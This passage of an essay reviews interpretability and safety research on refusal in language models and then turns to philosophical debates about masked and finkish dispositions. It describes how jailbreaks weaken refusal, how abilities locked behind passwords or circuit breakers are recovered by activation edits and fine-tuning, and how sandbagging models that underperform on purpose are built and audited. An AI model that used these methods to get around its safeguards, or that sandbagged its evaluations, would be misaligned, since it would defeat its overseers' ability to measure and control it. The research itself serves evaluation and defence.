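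Frank calls this head a gate. It comes just after layers 15 and 16, where the detection signal forms. On sensitive prompts it attends mainly to the sensitive word, and on control prompts to punctuation. The later heads, which Frank calls amplifiers, attend mostly to formatting and position. This suggests that they respond to a signal already in the running total and do not process the request again.

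Frank silenced the gate to see whether the later heads depend on it, and measured their contributions to refusal. Five of the six tested heads contributed less, and the sixth contributed more. In a smaller comparison on 20 pairs, silencing the gate reduced later contributions by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for ten randomly chosen heads at similar depths. Frank found the same order of events in two other models, although the gate was in a different place in each.

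| Model | Layer of the gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened when the gate is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 13 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The word "gate" may overstate how much these heads control refusal. Phi-4-mini still refused 30 out of 30 harmful requests when its gate was inactive, so other mechanisms must be able to produce refusal without it. Frank describes the gate as a trigger within a distributed process, and cautions that changes in internal measurements do not establish that the model's answers change. On the political prompts, Qwen3-8B refused outright only 9 times out of 120, so its measured push towards refusal usually did not lead to an outright refusal.

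Frank states other limits. The swap test covered only ten of Qwen3-8B's heads. MLPs supplied about 23% of the direct push towards refusal on varied prompts, and about 61% when the prompts all shared one topic, but the study does not show what they compute. Nine more models, with up to 72 billion parameters, went through only the screening stages. The experiments covered only political censorship and refusal of harmful requests. Other trained behaviour, such as protecting privacy, may work differently.

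Other studies also support a division between detecting harm and producing refusal. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) compares prompts that differ in one word and distinguishes heads that attend to the harmful word from heads that write a refusal signal while the model answers. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026), however, MLPs push towards refusal about equally on harmful and harmless prompts, while some attention heads push towards it only when the content is harmful. If this is right, some push towards refusal is always present, and harmful content adds enough to produce a refusal rather than switching on a process that was idle.

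### Separate representations of harm and refusal

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's activations mediates refusal. *Minionese* (2026) calls this result the geometric basis for the jailbreaks and defences that followed. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) later compared 11 categories of refusal and found distinct directions, typically with cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a core that the categories share.

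Researchers had often assumed that the refusal direction also represents harmfulness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this on three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last formatting token after it. At the end of the request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, so harmful requests that the model later accepted resembled those it refused. At the last formatting token, activations grouped mainly by whether the model refused, so accepted harmful requests resembled accepted harmless ones.

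Zhao and colleagues then extracted a direction from each position and added it to the activations for harmless requests. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%. Since this didn't distinguish the two directions, they followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model should answer with "Certainly" or "No". The answer should change to "Certainly" if a direction makes the model treat the request as harmful, but stay "No" if it only encourages words of refusal.

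Adding the harmfulness direction changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". This is good evidence that the directions do different things, but the refusal direction could still have a small effect on the judgement of harm, which a general push towards "No" would hide. The link from harm to refusal also varied in strength. In Llama-2 and Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than adding the refusal direction did.

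The separation between detecting harm and refusing helps explain why models sometimes refuse harmless requests and comply with harmful ones. When the models refused harmless requests, their activations usually still registered the requests as harmless. When jailbreaks succeeded, the activations often still registered harm, but the refusal signal was weak. Some persuasive prompts instead caused detection itself to fail by making the request register as harmless, which is the failure Chua and colleagues designed HARC to correct.

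Zhao and colleagues also trained the models further on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their internal measure of harmfulness hardly changed. A monitor that uses this measure could therefore keep working after the model stops refusing. Their monitor, built from Qwen2's activations, caught 75.0% of successful persuasive jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify requests. But on jailbreaks built from fixed templates, it caught 53.5% and Llama Guard 3 caught 91.4%.

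*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar separation between harm detection and refusal in a multilingual model. Harmful and harmless requests were easiest to tell apart around layer 9, while the change in activations that accompanies refusal grew towards the last layers and was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction. This separation could explain why a model can detect harm in several languages but refuse more reliably in some than in others.

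### Refusal training reuses existing circuitry

Part of this chain exists before fine-tuning. *Base LLMs refuse too* reported that base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no refusal training, already refuse some harmful requests. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured refusal rates for three base models: 15.6% for Mistral-7B, 35.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 48.0% for Llama-3-8B. They searched each model for a small circuit, a set of connected components, that could produce refusals by itself. The circuits they found contained less than 1% of the MLP neurons. With the other MLP neurons inactive, the models refused every harmful request in a held-out test set.

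The search rewarded refusing harmful requests but not answering harmless ones, so the circuits it found may produce refusals to almost anything without recognising harm. Each model also doesn't have one fixed refusal circuit. Separate searches of the same model found circuits that shared only about 26% of their components. When Yu and colleagues followed the refusal training of Llama-3-8B, the overlap between circuits at successive checkpoints fell from 98% to 78%.

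In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether refusal reuses existing circuitry. They trained small two-layer networks to copy either the first or the last token of a string, with earlier examples in the input showing which to copy. They then fine-tuned the networks to output a refusal token for one of the two tasks. By swapping activations between matched inputs, they found that refusal depended on the components that had mattered most for the original tasks, not only on a change at the output.

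The layout of those components also affected which requests the network refused. Some networks had practised both tasks equally throughout pretraining and used one shared pathway for both. When Bruijns and colleagues taught these networks to refuse one task, the networks also began to refuse the other. Networks that had started by practising mainly one task had more separate pathways and made this mistake much less often. A similar overlap might explain why chat models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. However, copying tokens is a very simple task, and large models may be organised differently.

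In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found signs that fine-tuning had given Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, a general feature for harmful requests, built from features for particular kinds of harm that the model had learned in pretraining. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that base models already show the internal relationship between refusing for safety and refusing for lack of knowledge, and that fine-tuning leaves it largely intact.

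### Millière's argument that alignment is shallow

In *Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment* (2025), the philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that current training gives models only shallow dispositions to behave well. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms can conflict. For example, if a student asks a model to argue a hateful position so they can practise for a debate, helping conflicts with avoiding harm, even if the student is sincere.

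A person who notices such a conflict can stop and consider which obligation matters more. People often fail to do so, especially under pressure, and fraudsters exploit this. Millière still thinks the ability to deliberate makes people much harder to manipulate than language models. In his view, an ordinary model has no comparable process, and its answer depends on which trained disposition the prompt's wording activates most strongly. An attacker can therefore succeed by making helpfulness more prominent.

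Millière calls the training shallow in two respects. First, it leaves unwanted abilities in place and only makes them harder to reach. Second, it teaches responses to particular kinds of prompt, and these responses generalise to similar prompts but not to unfamiliar attacks. Developers can train against each new attack, but only after it appears.

He considers the objection that models fall for far-fetched stories because they understand the world poorly. He replies that many successful attacks use plausible stories, and that a model can usually recognise an implausible one when asked directly. Zhao and colleagues found that a model's activations can register a request as harmful even when the model goes on to accept it, which supports his reply.

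Training models to reason before answering may not supply the missing deliberation. Millière found that DeepSeek R1, one such model, sometimes mentioned a safety concern in its reasoning and then gave the harmful answer anyway. He is more hopeful about deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about written safety policies, but notes that OpenAI's o1, which was trained this way, still failed against 28% of attacks in one demanding test. These examples are from early 2025, so they are weak evidence of how well the best current models deliberate.

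Later evidence counts against part of Millière's argument. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse in several ways and tested them on 2,000 jailbreak prompts unlike the training data. Training on pairs of better and worse answers, a form of the preference training that Millière considers shallow, cut compliance from 59.1% to 3.4% in Gemma-2-9B and to about 20% in the other two models. Training on written reasoning about safety left compliance between 36.6% and 45.3%. Millière's argument would suggest the opposite result, although the preference training used a different set of prompts, which may explain some of the gap. The preference-trained models also refused about a third of a set of harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

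Nguyen and colleagues found that each training method changed the refusal direction differently, and that training on reasoning produced the most distinct pattern. So these methods do more than add a standard layer of polite refusals. But no method spread refusal across many components while also preserving general ability and leaving behaviour that small edits could correct.

Defence probably does not require deliberation either. Millière dismisses methods that harden a model internally, such as representation rerouting, because attackers can still get around them and they increase refusals of harmless requests. But the Anthropic system described earlier held up well against human testers without relying on the main model to weigh one norm against another. Millière could reply that such a system protects users without giving the main model better dispositions.

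His claim that unwanted abilities remain is separate from his claim about unfamiliar attacks. A model could refuse reliably in every situation and still have the ability to give a harmful answer, or it could lose that ability and still respond badly to unfamiliar prompts. He supports the first claim partly with evidence that preference training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, accepts such findings for the models and attacks tested but treats the general depth of safety training as an open question. The claim that unwanted abilities remain is less controversial. Anthropic says that refusal training and output classifiers leave a model's stored knowledge unchanged, which fits Harding and Sharadin's view of RLHF.

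## What a safeguarded model still contains

If a tester cannot get a safeguarded model to give a harmful answer, the model may have lost the ability to give one, or the tester's methods may be too weak. To tell these apart, researchers have built models that they know retain an ability and checked which methods bring it out.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. The models learned to imitate a strong model's answers when the password was present and a much weaker model's answers when it was not. For example, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to write code as badly as a model with 1 billion unless the prompt contained the password. People without the password see only the weak performance, but someone who knows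 it can confirm that the model still has the ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across typical inputs for a task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the ability itself, for example by attaching a dictionary to a translation request. This definition excludes abilities that only fine-tuning can bring out, so a model could lack a capability in this sense and still gain it after a few training steps.

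Further training meant to reveal an ability may instead teach it to the model. Password-locked models also help with this problem, because they are built to have the ability already.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem also restored performance on other kinds, even those locked with a different password. One example cannot teach a model to program, so nearly all of the recovered ability must have been in the weights already.

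Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used the same technique in a contest between two teams. Sandbagging means performing worse on an evaluation than one could. One team built five models, some of which sandbagged, and the other tried to identify the sandbagging models. Each of these had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one task with its password than without it, to ensure that it was underperforming and had not lost the ability.

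Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the tested task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a performance gain after fine-tuning is not enough to show that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons.

### Circuit breaking on top of a lock

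In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues compared several ways of bringing out hidden abilities, using ordinary password-locked models and password-locked models to which they had also applied circuit breaking. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) explain in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* that password-locking trains a model to give different outputs when the password is missing, and that circuit breaking also trains its internal representations to differ, on the assumption that this makes the ability harder to recover.

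*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, by Linh Le, Hong Kiat Tan and David Williams-King, summarises results from Hofstätter and colleagues, who found that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities but steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations, could not. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning for evaluations.

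Le and colleagues questioned the verdict on steering. Instead of adding a vector, they set one component of the activations to the value it has when the password is present. They measured success as a share of the gap between locked and unlocked performance:

recovery = (accuracy after the edit − accuracy without the password) / (accuracy with the password − accuracy without it).

If a model scores 90% with the password and 10% without it, an edit that raises the lower score to 50% has a recovery of 50%. A negative recovery means the edit lowered the score.

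On eleven password-locked models, the edit recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap, about as much as fine-tuning did. In one model examined closely, the lock had a threshold. As the component was moved from its locked value towards its unlocked value, accuracy stayed low for more than half the way, then rose steeply. This helps explain why smaller pushes had failed.

Le and colleagues then added representation rerouting to a password-locked model of their own, and the edit stopped working. Recovery was −11%, compared with 99% for the same edit on a model with only the password lock. Fine-tuning and the other methods they tried recovered at most 19%.

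Le and colleagues concluded that the ability was "gated, not destroyed". With the password, the circuit-broken model's accuracy stayed within four percentage points of the base ceiling. When they removed the rerouting adapter, the plain password lock returned.

They also tried more elaborate fixed edits, which apply the same transformation to every question. One mapped the blocked activations onto the unblocked ones with an error of only 0.01 along the direction that the lock responds to, but it recovered nothing. They attribute this to the adapter acting again on every forward pass (each run of the model's function), so that later layers undo any correction made earlier. They limit this claim to the edits they tested, because other researchers have broken circuit breakers with attacks fitted to each input.

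Le and colleagues' plain locks are also adapters that act on every pass, yet a fixed edit gets around them, so acting on every pass cannot be the whole explanation. The relevant difference is probably that a plain lock depends heavily on a few directions in the activations, while rerouting keeps disturbing the activations after the point where the edit takes effect.

### Choosing the right answer and writing it coherently

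The result was different on a circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. When Le and colleagues looked only at which answer letter the model scored highest, their edit seemed to recover 89% of the gap. But when they let the model write freely, its text was often incoherent, scoring 0.45 for coherence compared with about 1.0 when the password was present. The edit recovered only 35% of the gap when they counted only coherent answers. The released models with plain locks wrote as coherently after the same edit as they did with the password.

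The higher figure shows that much of the relevant knowledge was still available without the password. The edit applied the same change to every question, so the correct letters must have come from the model. The lower figure is more relevant to whether the model could give a usable harmful answer, because a person who wants instructions needs readable text, and rerouting still prevented most of that.

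A test that scores only multiple-choice letters can overstate how far someone has undone a circuit breaker, but scoring only written answers can understate how much knowledge the model still contains.

### Why the fine-tuning results differ

Niyigaba and colleagues also tested the models of Hofstätter and colleagues. They looked for attention heads whose connections with other heads change when a model underperforms. They silenced those heads or trained small adjustments to them, then compared the results with those of existing methods. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two versions of Mistral, a base version and one trained to follow instructions.

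| Method | Plain lock, base | Plain lock, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester writes the start of the answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning through an adapter | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
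| Training adjustments to selected heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

Circuit breaking did not consistently make the ability harder to recover. Full fine-tuning raised the circuit-broken base model to 58.4%, but the plain-locked one only to 28.2%. Writing the start of the answer for the model worked slightly better on the circuit-broken base model than on the plain-locked one, but much worse on the circuit-broken instruct model.

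The three studies seem to disagree about fine-tuning. Hofstätter and colleagues found it the most reliable method. Le and colleagues found that it recovered at most 19% of the gap in their circuit-broken model, and Niyigaba and colleagues found that it worked well on one circuit-broken model and poorly on the other.

Part of the disagreement arises because the studies tested different models. Le and colleagues obtained their low figure on a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that they had circuit-broken themselves, while Niyigaba and colleagues used the larger Mistral models from the original study. The strength of rerouting depends on its training data and settings, so two models described as "circuit-broken" can have different degrees of protection.

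The measures also differ, with Le and colleagues reporting a share of the gap and Niyigaba and colleagues reporting raw accuracy. Guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%. The circuit-broken instruct model scored close to that after full fine-tuning, at 29.4%, and its results varied a lot between training runs. If a model starts near zero because its output is garbled, a rise to 25% may mean only that it has started naming valid options again. The base model's 58.4% is too high to explain this way. But Niyigaba and colleagues did not check whether the circuit-broken models' text was coherent, so even this figure may overstate what the model could write.

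The choice of training examples probably matters too. Niyigaba and colleagues took their demonstrations from MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, whereas the released models had learned to hide knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. Taylor and colleagues found that one demonstration of the affected task was enough, but that demonstrations of tasks where the model wasn't sandbagging did not help. This mismatch could explain why fine-tuning did so badly even on the plain locks, which other researchers had unlocked easily, but not why it did better on the circuit-broken models.

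A result from Niyigaba and colleagues also narrows the claim about fixed edits. Silencing the same selected heads for every question, with no further training, gave 61.1% on the circuit-broken base model and 36.8% on the instruct model. Some fixed edits can apparently get around some circuit breakers, at least when the test is to pick an answer.

### Does "gated, not destroyed" follow?

Le and colleagues thought the ability had survived rerouting mainly because the original lock returned when they removed the adapter, and because accuracy stayed high when they supplied the password.

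The first reason is very weak, because removing an adapter always restores the original weights, whatever the adapter did. Suppose a model needs a certain weight to be 3 to recall a fact, and the adapter adds −3. The complete model then computes with a weight of 0 and cannot recall the fact. Removing the adapter restores the 3, but this does not show that the model could recall the fact while the adapter was in place. If the disposition belongs to the base weights alone, the ability was never lost. If it belongs to the base weights together with the adapter, removing the adapter changes the system we are asking about.

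The password result is much better evidence because it comes from the complete model with the adapter in place. The password is only a short string of characters and supplies none of the knowledge the model needs to answer correctly, so if the model does so when it receives the password, it must already contain that knowledge.

But it is not surprising that the ability survived. The developers had used password-locking to train these models to answer correctly when the password was present, and the rerouting then targeted prompts without it. Le and colleagues do not describe the retain set they used for rerouting. If it included prompts with the password, the second round of training directly protected the ability, and even if it did not, that training was not aimed at removing the ability on those prompts.

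"Gated, not destroyed" fairly describes these test models, but it doesn't automatically apply to ordinary circuit breakers. A developer who wants to stop a model from helping with weapons doesn't choose a password under which it should still help, so no part of the training rewards the model for keeping the harmful ability.

The test models do establish the more limited point that rerouting can make a model fail a test, even after fine-tuning, while the ability remains in its weights. In Le and colleagues' model, for example, fine-tuning recovered less than a fifth of an ability that the password could restore almost completely. Neither poor performance nor resistance to fine-tuning is therefore enough to show that an ability has been removed.

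### A test without a password

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, provide more direct evidence about ordinary circuit breakers. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and wanted them not to know certain biology facts that are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless themselves. They measured the models' knowledge of these facts with versions of the WMDP-Bio benchmark.

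One study compared two safeguards meant to limit what models know about certain subjects. Filtering removed documents on those subjects from the training data, so the models had little chance to learn the facts. Circuit breaking was applied, with adapters at six layers, to a model trained on unfiltered data. In tests without tampering, the two safeguards reduced measured knowledge by comparable amounts. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

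O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on WikiText, a collection of ordinary Wikipedia articles. The circuit-broken model's scores on the biology questions rose quickly, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

The comparison suggests that the circuit-broken model still had most of the knowledge, and that unrelated training disrupted whatever was blocking it. If the Wikipedia articles had taught it the missing facts, the filtered models should have learned them too. Adding a form of adversarial training to the circuit breaker did not keep the knowledge blocked.

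This is the best evidence here that an ordinary circuit breaker leaves an ability in place, since nobody had trained the model to keep the knowledge under a special condition. But the evidence is limited because the models were small and had no training as chat assistants. The circuit breaker also targeted factual knowledge, while Zou and colleagues trained theirs on harmful replies. Finally, the tests measured whether a model could identify correct answers rather than whether it tended to help with harmful requests.

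In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues gave the models a passage containing the answer to each question. Filtered models could usually find the answer there, but those that also had a circuit breaker did poorly. Filtering seems to leave a model without certain knowledge but able to use it if someone supplies it, whereas circuit breaking seems to interfere with how the model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from. Every combination of safeguards failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

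### Preference training and toxic language

Preference training can also leave unwanted components in place. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimisation (DPO) by using it to make GPT-2-medium, a small model from 2019, produce less toxic text. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate model to score them.

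Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the model's running total. Lee, Bai and colleagues found neurons whose vectors make insults and obscenities more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but barely changed these vectors. Throughout the model, the cosine similarity between the parameters before and after DPO was above 0.99.

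Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the activations, so prompts that used to trigger the toxic neurons now did so less strongly. Lee, Bai and colleagues describe this as bypassing the toxic components. To check this, they made seven of these neurons easier to trigger, and toxicity rose to 0.458, roughly its original level.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that this explanation was incomplete. In models that had not yet gone through DPO, they set the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity to their post-DPO activations. In GPT-2-medium, this lowered toxicity from 0.545 to 0.465 on their scale, whereas DPO lowered it to 0.210. These neurons therefore accounted for about 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. In three newer models, the share was between 2.5% and 16.5%.

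The rest of the effect came from small shifts across the other neurons. About half of all neurons came to push less towards toxicity and the other half slightly more, with a net reduction. Some of the neurons that helped already pushed away from toxic language, and DPO made them push harder.

The two studies are compatible. Lee, Bai and colleagues showed that the toxic components were still there and could still produce toxic text if something activated them. Yang and colleagues showed that reducing the activation of those components is only a small part of how DPO works. But the changes are spread over so many neurons that the causal basis of the toxic behaviour and the factor that opposes it may not be separate parts of the trained model.

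### Methods that come closer to removal

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that behaves as though it had never learned something can still contain what it learned. They trained one small model on English and Korean text, and a second, which they called the oracle, on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable.

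They then trained both models on Korean, and the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. Its outputs had matched those of a model that had never seen Korean, but its weights still held something useful for producing it. The same happened with models that had learned multiplication and division.

They also trained a third model to match the oracle, starting from random weights. It learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. Like the bilingual model, it had copied the oracle's behaviour, but it had no earlier knowledge of Korean. So the difference in learning speed came from what the weights already contained when the matching began.

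A model that relearns an ability quickly may have kept only part of what it needed and got the rest from the new training, as Lewis's glass gets its missing property from the blow. Fast relearning therefore does not prove that the whole ability was still there. The comparison does show that two models can behave almost identically and still differ greatly in what they can learn quickly.

Lee, Foote and colleagues used this finding to improve unlearning, which is training meant to make a model lose a particular ability. Existing unlearning methods suppress the ability, but a little fine-tuning brings it back. They therefore added a second stage, distillation, in which a new model with random weights learns to imitate the first model's outputs after unlearning. The new model learns the behaviour present in those outputs but acquires little of the suppressed ability. In several tests, it relearned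 the unwanted ability almost as slowly as a model that had never had it.

Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one partway and then repairing it:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise.

The parameter α, from 0 to 1, controls how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. The model does not change at α = 0, and nothing of the old weights remains when α and β are both 1. At values in between, the damaged model needs less training to recover its useful abilities but also keeps more of the unwanted ability. At the strongest settings, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute.

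The results were weaker on a more realistic task. When Lee, Foote and colleagues applied the method to weapons-related knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, it slowed relearning but lowered the model's general knowledge score by nearly five percentage points on average. Some other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they did not train the model long enough after damaging it.

Filtering the data before training avoids having to remove knowledge later. O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9% from a later stage, with no measurable loss of unrelated knowledge. They then trained the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the filtered subjects. The models regained much less of the missing knowledge than models with safeguards added after training, which usually fail within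 a few hundred steps.

Even so, O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a large number in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred could probably run thousands. They think an attacker would have more trouble getting good training text. The attacker would be teaching the model, and so would need to have the knowledge already or know where to find it.

Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for tendencies. Other researchers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of training data and found that the models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues examined models from one of those projects and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. They suggest that developers can filter out precise scientific facts because few documents contain them, whereas a model needs no particular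 facts to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request. If they are right, a model could lack the knowledge to answer a question about a dangerous pathogen correctly and still be disposed to try.

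## The case against intrinsic finks

Some philosophers hold that intrinsic finks are impossible. According to Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, they think that if an object seems to have both a disposition and an intrinsic fink to it, we should say that it doesn't have the disposition. They hold the same view about masks.

The two sides can agree on every physical detail of a case and still disagree about which dispositions the object has. The disagreement matters because other philosophical theories rely on intrinsic finks. Kittle mentions Michael Smith's account of the ability to do otherwise, which belongs to the debate about free will, and C. B. Martin and John Heil's account of rule-following. Handfield and Bird made their case against intrinsic finks in reply to Martin and Heil.

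### Following a rule

The puzzle about rules comes from Saul Kripke's interpretation of Wittgenstein. Don means addition by "plus". Van means "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are less than 57, and otherwise gives 5. If neither has ever been given a number as large as 57, their answers to the same questions have always matched. The puzzle is what makes it true that they mean different things.

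Don and Van seem to have different dispositions, since Don would answer 125 if asked for 68 plus 57, and Van would answer 5. Kripke objected that dispositions can't determine which rule people follow, because people make mistakes. Suppose someone who means addition is asked for 189 plus 277 and answers 456 instead of 466. On the simple conditional analysis, this person was disposed to answer 456. If dispositions determine the rule, the person was correctly following some odd rule on which 456 is the right answer, and mistakes are impossible. Kripke also pointed out that some numbers are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, so nobody is disposed to add them correctly.

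Martin and Heil answered that the person has the disposition to add correctly, but that something finks or masks it. Handfield and Bird accept this when the interference comes from outside, such as when a loud noise makes someone slip. But people also make mistakes in a silent room with plenty of paper and coffee, because they forget to carry a digit or their attention wanders. In those cases the interference comes from within the person, so Martin and Heil's answer requires intrinsic finks or masks.

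### The enchanted glass

Handfield and Bird argue against intrinsic finks by changing the sorcerer example from *Finkish Dispositions*. In their version, the sorcerer enchants the glass in advance instead of standing guard over it. The enchantment is an intrinsic property that would make the glass lose its usual molecular structure if anything struck it. They find it plausible that this glass isn't fragile. In their view, it has already lost its causal basis for fragility. The molecular structure is still there, but the sorcerer has added another intrinsic property to it.

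On Lewis's reformed analysis, by contrast, the enchanted glass is fragile, because it still has the molecular structure and would break if someone struck it and it kept that structure for long enough. Lewis was willing to accept this kind of result. Handfield and Bird report that he suggested a thing with an intrinsic fink to its fragility would be disposed to break when struck and also disposed not to break when struck. They doubt that this is coherent, but the example alone doesn't refute it. The disagreement is about whether the basis of fragility is only the structure that would cause the breaking, or everything inside the glass that affects whether it breaks.

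### Three ways to describe a uranium pile

Handfield and Bird's second example is a pile of uranium above its critical mass, which is disposed to melt down. Boron rods beside the pile are connected to a fail-safe mechanism. If radiation rises too high, the mechanism drops the rods into the pile, where they absorb radiation and stop the reaction. Bird used a similar example in 1998 to illustrate masks. As Schrenk explains, the rods do not alter the uranium's intrinsic structure, so the uranium remains disposed to undergo a chain reaction even while the rods prevent one.

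In the 2008 paper, Handfield and Bird ask which object is supposed to have the disposition to melt down. If it is the uranium alone, the disposition is there throughout, because the uranium keeps its highly fissile atoms. If it is the uranium together with the raised rods, that object is also disposed to melt down, and would do so if the rods stayed raised. But the mechanism, which is outside this object, would lower them. The object would then no longer be disposed to melt down, so its original disposition was finkish.

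Handfield and Bird say that the system made up of the uranium, the rods and the mechanism has no disposition to melt down, as long as the mechanism works. When the rods drop, they mask the uranium's disposition to melt down, and the mechanism finks that disposition in the uranium and rods together. The complete system has no such disposition to mask or fink. The physical events are the same under all three descriptions.

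Turyn's *On dispositional masks* makes a similar distinction but takes no position on whether masks can be intrinsic. Bubble wrap masks a glass's fragility, but the glass and wrap together are a different object, which isn't disposed to break when dropped.

The uranium example also suggests why someone might believe in intrinsic finks by mistake. A person who says that the complete system is disposed to melt down may be crediting the whole with a disposition that only the uranium has. Lauren Ashwell, who defends intrinsic finks and masks, replies that there isn't always a suitable part. Her example is a sour fruit that tastes sweet because it contains Miraculin, a real protein that makes sour food taste sweet. The fruit may have no separate part that is free of the protein. We also can't always find out what the fruit would be like without the protein, because it might have other effects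 there, so that removing it would stop the fruit from being sour. The enchanted glass raises the same difficulty, since an enchantment is not a separate part of the glass.

### Lactase and milk

Handfield and Bird extend their view to masks with the example of Joon, who is lactose intolerant. His body doesn't produce lactase, the enzyme that breaks down the lactose in milk, so milk normally gives him discomfort. When he wants a milky drink, he mixes lactase into it and feels fine. He is still lactose intolerant, but the added lactase masks the disposition.

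Jim's body produces lactase, which breaks down the lactose in his gut just as the added lactase does in Joon's. Nobody would say that Jim has a masked lactose intolerance. Handfield and Bird think this is because Jim's lactase production is intrinsic to him, whereas the lactase in Joon's drink is extrinsic. They conclude that a thing with an intrinsic fink or mask for a disposition does not have that disposition.

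This is probably their most persuasive example because it involves no magic and the ordinary verdict is clear. But Tugby (2016), in *On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions*, points out an odd consequence. Jim's lactase is extrinsic to the milk. If extrinsic masks leave dispositions in place, the milk is disposed to make Jim ill when he drinks it, but Jim is not disposed to become ill when he drinks the milk. A defender of Handfield and Bird could say that milk is disposed to upset only people who lack lactase. But this is how Lewis handles poisons and antidotes, and if we may do it whenever we like, we could eliminate most masks by redescribing the dispositions they block.

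Michael Fara raised a different objection, using the example of a man who gets a stomach ache whenever he eats lemons, unless he drinks some milk first. After the man drinks the milk and before he eats a lemon, Fara says, he is still disposed to get a stomach ache from lemons, even though the milk is now inside him. But Fara concedes that an operation that permanently improved the man's digestion would remove the disposition.

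Handfield and Bird reply that something can be inside an object without being intrinsic to it. A person sitting in an office is not an intrinsic feature of the office, and milk that merely lines the stomach may not be intrinsic to the man who drank it. In case Fara is right, they also offer a weaker version of their view, on which an object lacks a disposition if it has a *relatively permanent* intrinsic fink or mask to it. On this version, being drunk may mask someone's disposition to add correctly without removing it, while a poor memory or a lasting weakness of concentration would still count against having the disposition. The weaker version is enough for their argument against Martin and Heil, since many of the limits on human arithmetic are permanent. But it doesn't specify how long a safeguard has to last before it changes which dispositions a thing has.

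### Choi's tests

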